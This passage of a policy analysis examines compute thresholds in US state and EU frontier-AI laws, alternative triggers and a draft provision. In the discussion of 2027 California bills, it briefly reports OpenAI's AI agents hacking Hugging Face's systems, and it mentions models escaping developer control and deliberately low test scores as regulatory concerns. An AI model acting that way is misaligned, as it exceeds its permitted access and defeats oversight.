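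Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* applied this defence to Newsom's veto the following month. It proposed a two-stage system in which developers would test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon, and regulators would impose restrictions only if the tests found any. If a generation of models proved harmless, regulators could raise the threshold.

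The article's best point is that the alternative, measuring every new model's actual risks, would mean running expensive tests on thousands of models that almost certainly pose none. Many start-ups could not afford those tests. In the worked example of 1,000 firms, examining every firm was no better than having no law. Other possible triggers, such as the number of users, often can't be measured until after release.

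Transformer also said a company was unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government to hide the training run. This is plausible, but it doesn't answer Ball, who worried that developers could legally get the same capability with less compute. For newer models that gain much of their ability after the initial training run, Transformer suggested counting the later computation too, or covering any model with similar capabilities to models above the threshold. It admitted that the latter was "a bit of a fudge".

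Transformer and Ball were partly discussing different periods. Transformer focused on catching a dangerous capability when it first appeared, probably in one of the largest models, and deliberately set aside the question of what should happen once smaller models had it too. Ball's objection is most serious at that later stage.

The filter defence suits the 2023 order, which mainly required reports, better than it suits SB 1047, because many of that bill's duties applied before anyone had tested the model.

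### How SB 53 passed

After the veto, Newsom asked for policy recommendations from a group of experts led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In its June 2025 report, the group agreed that a single threshold metric was inadequate, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The group advised legislators to create ways to update the numbers and "to change the metrics altogether".

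The experts also cautioned against general measures of a developer's size. A small company could build a powerful and risky model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. A size test might also cover a large company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

In July 2025, Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, to draw on these recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. By September it differed from SB 1047 in almost everything except its compute threshold:

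| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Financial test | Over $100 million to train the model | Over $500 million in annual revenue for the heavier duties |
| Main approach | Required safeguards, and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Developers publish their own safety practices and must follow them |
| Outside audits | Yes | No |
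| Changing the threshold | State body could issue regulations | State agency advises; the legislature decides |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the training run's compute cost, then 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

Late amendments narrowed SB 53 considerably. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped audits that would have started in 2030, reduced the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

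The amendments removed models below the compute threshold, which an earlier version of the bill had included, so the bill still depended on compute at least as much as before. They also gave more weight to revenue, the kind of measure the experts had warned about. The state's Department of Technology may recommend replacing either measure, but only the legislature can do it.

Anthropic, one of the companies SB 53 would regulate, supported the bill. In its letter to the committee, it welcomed disclosure duties in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and said these duties would formalize what it and several competitors already did. The law would therefore require little extra work from careful developers. Anthropic argued that it would also stop them from cutting back on safety under competitive pressure.

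Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They wanted it to "focus on model risk, not developer size" and cited the experts' warning about DeepSeek. They said the bill ignored developers with revenue below $500 million, which was an exaggeration, since those developers still had to publish a short report on each new model, notify the state of serious incidents and respect whistleblower protections. The groups also asked for lighter penalties and 60 days to correct violations.

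The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The signed law kept the 10^26 threshold (Mayer Brown, 2025). Comparing the two bills suggests that lighter duties mattered more to the final bill's success than a better proxy. But the comparison can't separate the effect of the lighter duties from that of the expert report, whose recommendations Newsom had commissioned.

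### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act went through similar changes. The legislature's original version covered models above 10^26 operations whose compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An amendment adopted California's revenue test for large developers. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

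The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts compute from fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Developers therefore cannot leave these later stages of training out of the total, which closes one of the gaps Transformer had discussed. They must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

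Illinois's law takes effect the same day. It puts most duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law keeps the same compute threshold but adds a heavier duty. It is the first US state law to require independent audits, which California had dropped, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audit duty begins in 2028, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*).

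### Europe's presumption

The EU's AI Act relies on compute less rigidly. Under Article 51, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act classifies a model with such capabilities as posing systemic risk, which gives its provider extra duties. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

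Under Article 52, the provider can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that, exceptionally, its model does not pose systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. As under the Digital Markets Act, the company has to make the case for an exemption.

The Commission can designate dangerous models that fall below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. According to the California committee's analysis, the Commission can consider the size of the model and its training data, its performance on tests, and its reach, including whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

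The Commission can also amend the threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. EPA had no such power when it rewrote the tonnage thresholds for greenhouse gases. The Act directs the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it.

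By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism, presumably a stronger one than Article 52 provides. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. It preferred to keep the threshold separate from a broader simplification of the EU's digital rules. That simplification produced the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* in July 2026.

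In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. The rules were due to become enforceable that August with a threshold based on 2023 technology.

The claim that the 10^25 threshold is outdated can support either raising or lowering it. As computing gets cheaper, more firms cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to spare small developers. But there is also a case for lowering it, because better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute. France and Germany stressed the burden on firms, whereas a bill now before California's legislature would lower that state's threshold to the EU's figure.

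### Who has argued for no law?

Few of the main critics argued directly that the flaws of compute as a measure justified having no law. Newsom, the California business groups and the French and German governments wanted a different trigger or a different number. Ball came closer to making that argument, but he would have kept some reporting.

Federal pre-emption, in which Congress overrides state laws, could also leave no law in place, without any argument about compute. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. A moratorium with no federal standard would have removed the states' duties along with their thresholds. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that SB 53 followed the moratorium's defeat.

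Supporters of pre-emption often object to having a different law in every state. That is a reason for a single federal law, which could also use a compute threshold. Anthropic made a version of this argument and said it would prefer federal regulation, but it supported SB 53 because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Someone who wants to override state laws without replacing them is in effect arguing for no law, even if they never mention the threshold.

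In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order that sought to take control of AI regulation from the states. PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week later. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and California's Attorney General was still monitoring compliance with SB 53 a year later.

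The industry has not been consistent either. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that executives of the top AI companies met Trump in September 2026 and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. Combined with pre-emption, self-regulation would leave general law, such as liability for damage, as the main legal check on these models.

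The existing state laws have support outside AI safety campaign groups. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, published *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), which calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes so quickly. This supports the disclosure duties more than the use of compute to decide who must disclose.

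### Stricter duties and a lower threshold

On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced several bills for the 2027 session. Attorney General Rob Bonta is backing two that would go well beyond SB 53.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 would lower the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). Its strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on research and development for advanced AI (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). This test would replace the $500 million revenue test and partly answer the experts' complaint about it. A large retailer that is only trying out AI would have high revenue but spend little on developing advanced AI, while a well-funded start-up might spend heavily on it and have little revenue.

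The bill would also put state-assigned evaluators inside large developers and let officials issue emergency orders. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

Bauer-Kahan says it is unclear whether SB 53 required companies to report any of the past year's incidents. In one of them, OpenAI's AI agents hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta has sued OpenAI over the attack. A lower compute threshold would probably not have made the reporting duty clearer, because OpenAI almost certainly trained models above 10^26 already. The uncertainty more likely comes from another of the 2025 amendments, which limited some reportable incidents to those that caused harm. For example, a model that escapes its developer's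 control counts under that category only if someone dies or is injured.

SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, would restrict how fast the largest companies can use AI to improve AI. It covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. From April 2027, such a developer could devote only a set share of its computing power to that research and would have to wait before using a new model to help build better ones. The bill does not yet specify the share or the waiting period.

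The sharpest criticism of SB 27's compute threshold comes from supporters of the bill. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) welcome the bill's potential to slow AI development, and they have advised one of its co-sponsors. But they point out that the restrictions do not cover models trained on fewer than 10^25 operations, so a company could do its research with those. They think algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below the threshold could outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would allow.

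The spending test has a similar gap, because only research on models above 10^25 operations counts towards the $1 billion. A company that spent $3 billion could escape the bill if $2.1 billion went on smaller models. Developers could also choose how to count their operations, and might pass research to start-ups that the bill does not cover.

Ball had also predicted that better algorithms would let developers escape a compute threshold, and he concluded that governments should stop using compute to trigger regulation. Lifland and colleagues respond to the same problem by asking the legislature to remove or revise the exemption for models below 10^25, so that the law covers more models.

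## Which of these defences hold for AI compute?

Defenders of the older thresholds mostly made five claims: the quantity was cheap to measure, it tracked the risk closely enough, the rule covered few firms, nobody had a better measure, and officials could correct the threshold later. For AI, the claim about risk has weakened most since 2024, because developers have found several ways to make a model more capable without using much more training compute.

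### Cheap to count, hard to check

A developer can count training compute in two ways. It can multiply the number of chips by their speed, how fully it used them and how long they ran, or it can use the formula based on parameters and tokens. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the two methods in 23 cases and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That is small compared with the tenfold gap between the EU and US thresholds. Developers also know the total before the main training run begins, usually weeks before, because they have to reserve the chips.

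Deciding which operations count is harder. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. A rule that counted only the training operations would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count the self-play, because the moves depended on the state of the model at the time and would be much less useful for training another one. They would exclude the compute used to produce standard datasets, which many developers can reuse. Developers of language models have started to use similar methods, so this choice now matters for their models too.

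Outsiders have much more trouble measuring AI compute. Anyone could check the width of a British car's cylinders, but AI developers increasingly withhold parameter counts and dataset sizes, and the most capable systems are also the least transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The research group Epoch AI estimates compute from whatever developers do publish. According to its *Data on AI Models*, its most confident estimates are accurate to within a factor of 3, and its speculative ones only to within a factor of 30.

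*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical way to verify them. In this respect, compute figures are like the injury rates that employers report to OSHA. Cloud companies' billing records could provide a check, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. But they would not cover a developer that owns its data centres, and no single company's records would show all of a training run split among several. So a developer that wants to report its compute honestly can measure it easily, but a regulator who doubts the figure needs a legal right to see the records.

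### What does compute still predict?

It is well established that larger training runs make language models better at predicting the next piece of text, and Erben and colleagues cite supporting data on 231 models. But compute only weakly predicts a model's average score across many practical tasks, and it is an unreliable guide to performance on any single task. This is a problem for a safety law because the worry is often about one particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

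*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) summarizes an early critique of compute thresholds that the computer scientist Sara Hooker published in 2024. Hooker called the thresholds shortsighted, arguing that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, that more compute does not always mean more risk, and that thresholds ignore improvements that come from how people use a model after training. Most of what has happened since supports her claim that the relationship is unstable.

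Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, took 90% to 99% of training compute, according to a 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. The Chinese company DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning to a model it had already pre-trained. This used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training and raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%. By the essay's estimate, OpenAI got a similar improvement with less than a tenth of the pre-training compute in developing its o1 model. OpenAI has not published the figures, and some of the improvement came from letting the model reason for longer before answering.

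Laws that count all training compute include reinforcement learning, but they count an operation spent on it the same as one spent on pre-training, even when it improves the model's abilities far more. A newer and better model can therefore have a lower total than its predecessor. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The same analysis predicted that GPT-6 would probably not repeat this drop. Developers were expanding reinforcement learning so quickly in 2025 that it may eventually push the totals back up.

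Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher", creates a different gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the compute. A law that counts only the student's training compute could cover the teacher and miss the student. Erben and colleagues would also count the operations the teacher performs to guide the student, which closes part of this gap.

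But distillation requires an existing model to learn from. It lets a developer match an existing capability with little compute, and does much less to help anyone reach a new one first. It therefore undermines a threshold meant to cover every dangerous model more than it undermines one meant to identify the first.

Training thresholds don't count inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately might require only 10^24 in one that makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer. The figures are illustrative, but the principle is sound. Tools such as web search and programming software also add capability, and customers can attach them long after the developer has counted the training compute.

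Even so, the sharpest of these critics would keep the threshold for a limited purpose. Ansari rejects the claim that training compute determines capability among the most advanced models, but still calls compute thresholds a useful way to decide which models deserve a closer look. According to the Epoch AI essay, new capabilities will probably keep appearing first among the models with the most compute. Erben and colleagues call compute the best proxy available before release and would use it to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their support is less surprising because one of them, Lennart Heim, had co-written the general defence of compute thresholds a year earlier.

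The link is therefore probably good enough for choosing which models to examine, but too weak to show that a model below the threshold is safe. In the worked example of 1,000 firms, the threshold was worthwhile only because the firms above it were much more likely than average to be dangerous. Nobody has comparable figures for AI models, so it is uncertain whether a compute threshold meets this condition. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between a model's capabilities and the risk it poses to society is still poorly understood.

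### How fast the threshold drifts

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that needs *C* operations today will need this many after *t* years:

compute needed = *C* ÷ *r*^*t*

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its level each year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. A developer could then reproduce it with far less compute than the American threshold, and about five weeks later with less than the European one.

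Threefold a year is near the low end of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between about threefold and fourfold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance of it being between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a higher figure.

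| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after two years (10^26 today) | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The estimates vary so much because researchers have little data. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, and some train their models to do well on the tests that researchers use to compare them. Ho also doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly gain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would imply that the newer model used compute about a million times more efficiently. Yet their designs are fairly similar. He thinks better training data accounts for much of the difference.

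Some improvements also save more compute in larger training runs. In one set of experiments that Ho describes, replacing an older design with the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and 26 at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues at much larger scales, which nobody has tested, small developers would gain less than the headline rates suggest, and dangerous capabilities would become achievable below the threshold more slowly than the table implies.

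A given capability takes less and less compute to reach, but the largest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models, but it also misses a growing number with the capabilities that once alarmed its drafters.

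### Should the number go up or down?

Which defences hold depends on what the law is for. If the law is meant to reveal new capabilities when they first appear, the threshold should rise to stay near the largest training runs. If it is meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold should fall.

| Aim | Yearly change | Threshold after two years (10^26 today) |
|---|---|---|
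| Follow the largest training runs | Rises 5-fold | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Keep covering the same capability, 3-fold estimate | Falls 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Keep covering the same capability, 10-fold estimate | Falls 10-fold | 10^24 |

Under the tenfold estimate, the right thresholds for the two aims differ by a factor of 2,500 after two years. People may therefore disagree about which way the threshold should move even if they agree about the technology.

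Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 covers older models that probably do not pose systemic risks. Their argument is strongest if the regulator has few staff and wants early warning. As with the computer export limits, the drawback is that a higher threshold would no longer cover new models with capabilities that are dangerous today.

A threshold that tracks the largest training runs is also a little like EPA's cap on chromium in sewage sludge, which identified unusual levels without showing that they were harmful. With AI, though, an unusually large run is a reason to investigate, because nobody yet knows what a model trained on more compute than any before it can do. That uncertainty justifies requiring the developer to test the model, but would not by itself justify a ban.

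If the threshold is lowered, the law soon covers many more models and developers. Training a model with 10^25 operations cost tens of millions of dollars in mid-2025, so at the same prices 10^24 would cost a few million, which many more organisations can afford. A threshold that started at 10^26 and fell tenfold a year would reach 10^23 in three years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 in May 2025.

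One reason to raise the compute threshold, even if the law targets a fixed capability, is that the same capability may do less harm as society adapts, for example by using AI to defend against the threats that AI creates. Erben and colleagues mention this possibility but have no measure of it. A legislator who relied on it would need evidence that the defences were in place.

### How many models and developers?

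Epoch AI's latest count lists 33 publicly announced models above 10^25 operations, from 12 developers, with the newest dating from mid-2025. Another 22 might be above the threshold, but too little is known about them to tell. Of the 33, only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. Developers announced about two models a month above 10^25 during 2024. At that pace the total would have roughly doubled by December 2026, and the growth in training runs suggests that the pace has increased.

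Forecasters expect the number of models above the compute thresholds to rise steeply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* predicts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. In 2025, Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above the American threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, or 10 with slow investment and 80 with fast investment. It expected more than 200 by 2030. These figures leave out models that developers keep secret, and they count a model and its fine-tuned versions only once.

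These numbers are far below the nearly 82,000 permit applications a year that EPA expected for greenhouse gases. There are also far fewer firms than models, so the claim that the rule covers few firms still holds, and will probably hold for some years at a threshold of 10^26. Whether 200 models would be too many depends on the duties the rule imposes. A developer can publish one safety framework for all its models, but a regulator testing each model properly might struggle with 20.

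A threshold tied to the largest training run would keep the number of models it covers nearly constant. Epoch AI's median forecast for 2030 includes only 11 new models with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

### Would another trigger do better?

Critics have proposed several replacements for compute. Each one avoids some of its faults.

| Trigger | Known before training? | How easily can a regulator check it? | Main gap |
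|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | With access to records | Distilled models; compute used when answering |
| Developer's research spending | Yes | From accounts, though firms can relabel costs | Cheap copies of expensive models |
| Developer's revenue | Yes | Easily, from accounts | Well-funded start-ups with few sales |
| Number of users | No | Fairly easily for online services | Unreleased and downloadable models |
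| Measured capability | No | By expensive testing | Dangers that nobody tested for |
| Distance from the frontier | No | Only with an agreed ranking | Older models that are still dangerous |

Research spending is the most promising substitute for compute as a threshold. Developers usually reinvest what they save through better algorithms, so their spending stays high even if a particular model needs less compute. Spending can also include teacher models, failed experiments, data and reinforcement learning, so it can cover whichever methods matter in a given year.

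A fixed spending threshold also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. These totals include more than research, but they suggest that a threshold such as the $100 million in California's AB 1 could quickly stop identifying the leading developers. A spending threshold would also miss a small company that distilled a dangerous model from someone else's.

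Revenue is easier to verify than compute but less closely linked to danger. It is best used to exempt firms that could not afford to comply. The number of users is a reasonable proxy for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but not for terrorism, because a terrorist group needs only one account. It also misses models that a company uses only internally. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a model can cause harm without reaching the public.

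Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about, but it is known only after training, when someone could already have stolen the model or used it internally. A developer that wanted to escape the rule would also have a reason to make its model score badly. The regulator would still need a way to choose which models to test.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best. A law could apply this definition using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024 and stood at 166 in September 2026, so "within a year of the best" would then have meant a score of 152 or more. This threshold would update automatically, but developers could not be sure before training whether their systems would reach it, and one company's breakthrough could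 exempt all its rivals from the law. Unlike the merger threshold, which follows an official government figure, it would also depend on the methods of a private group, Epoch AI, which changed the statistics behind its index in November.

Combining measures can work better than using any one alone, depending on how legislators join them. California's SB 53 applies most of its duties only to developers that meet both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so it misses every case that either threshold misses. A rule that requires meeting only one threshold is broader, but it catches every harmless case that either threshold catches. That broader rule is justified if the duties are light, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. A regulator should look at the results of the model tests before imposing anything heavier.

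No single measure can replace compute before training begins, but compute combined with research spending would probably work better than compute alone. The claim that no better measure exists is therefore too strong.

### Can officials keep up?

The European Commission has been able to amend the AI Act's threshold since the Act took effect in August 2024. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing a report on an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In September 2026 Ansari still gave the threshold as 10^25. If the compute needed for a given capability had been falling tenfold a year, it would have fallen more than a hundredfold over that period.

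The review periods in older laws are far too long to keep up with a tenfold yearly fall. Such a fall would add up to a factor of 100,000 over the five years between Clean Air Act reviews, compared with about 3.2 over the six months between the reviews that Erben and colleagues propose.

Indexation would be quicker, but it works for only one of the two aims. A law could tie its threshold to the largest known training run, and Erben and colleagues suggest a tenth of that run's compute. A fixed danger has no comparable index, because estimates differ widely on how fast the compute needed to reach it is falling. If it falls threefold a year, the threshold would have to be divided by 9 over two years, but MIRI's estimate would divide it by 3,600, so for now somebody has to set this threshold by judgment.

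### A provision, clause by clause

The following sketch assumes light duties. A developer would have to notify an authority before training a covered model, test the model for dangerous capabilities and report the results.

1. *Purpose.* This law exists to find dangerous capabilities in the most advanced AI models before their developers use or release them.
2. *Measure.* Developers shall count every operation that updates the model's parameters or produces training material specific to that model.
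3. *Number.* The law covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the most capable model of any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research in the past year. The authority shall publish the reasons for both figures.
4. *Designation.* The authority may add any other model that matches a covered model on tests of dangerous capabilities.
5. *Rebuttal.* A developer may have a model released from the duties by showing that it has no dangerous capability beyond those of models the authority has already cleared. The duties apply until the authority decides.
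6. *Review.* Every six months the authority shall decide whether to change the figures, and shall publish how many models and developers each option would cover.
7. *Default.* If the authority misses a review, the figures stay the same and anyone may ask a court to order one.

The purpose clause follows EPA's experience with building sites, where changing the statutory aim made the threshold easier to defend. A stated aim would also help officials decide whether to raise or lower the AI threshold. The strongest objection is that a law aimed at the most advanced models would miss known dangers. A small model that copies last year's most dangerous one is not among the most advanced, so the law would cover it only if officials designated it.

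New York's RAISE Act already counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning when measuring compute. The test for training material comes from Erben and colleagues, who also raise the main objection, that any definition encourages developers to favour methods that fall just outside it, much as Britain's horsepower formula did with engine design. A definition can also discourage useful methods such as merging two models, which adds their compute together without adding their capabilities in proportion.

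The 10^26 figure has precedents in three state laws, and the $1 billion figure appears in California's SB 27. Regulators can justify a threshold as EPA did, by setting out how much each option would cover, which in EPA's case was the land covered at each possible acreage. Critics could fairly reply that such a comparison shows what each option does but not why 10^26 is better than 5 × 10^25. In US courts, that gap would be a much bigger problem for an agency than for a legislature. Because the two triggers are separate, a court could also strike down one and leave the other in force.

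The power to designate has precedents in the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act's classification rules (European Commission, *Article 51*). The objection is that officials may never use the power, as happened with large financial firms after 2014, or may not know which small models to examine. Comparing a model with one the law already covers should make a designation easier to defend, as it seems to have done for Apple's iPadOS. To find candidates, the authority could look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, a method Erben and colleagues suggest for catching false reports.

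The rebuttal clause resembles Article 52 of the AI Act and puts the burden of proof on the developer. In the worked example, the harm from mistakenly releasing a firm from its duties could outweigh the savings from releasing every harmless firm. Tests can miss a capability, so the authority should grant few requests for release while the duties remain light. If legislators later made the duties heavier, release should become easier to obtain.

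The Clean Air Act is the model for a scheduled review that can raise or lower a limit. Developers would object that they plan years ahead and cannot work with a figure that changes every six months. Applying each change only to training runs that start afterwards would answer part of this objection. Companies could still sue over each decision, and the authority could still rely on the industry's own forecasts, as the White House did with the Itanium servers.

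Keeping the threshold unchanged if no review takes place is also borrowed from the air limits. The threshold could then become outdated through neglect, as the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions has, because a right to sue helps only if somebody wants the review. Legislators could instead make the threshold rise automatically to a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run if the review is missed. That would keep the number of covered models manageable, but it would give anyone who wanted a weaker law a reason to obstruct the review, and a single enormous training run by one company could exempt all its competitors from the law.
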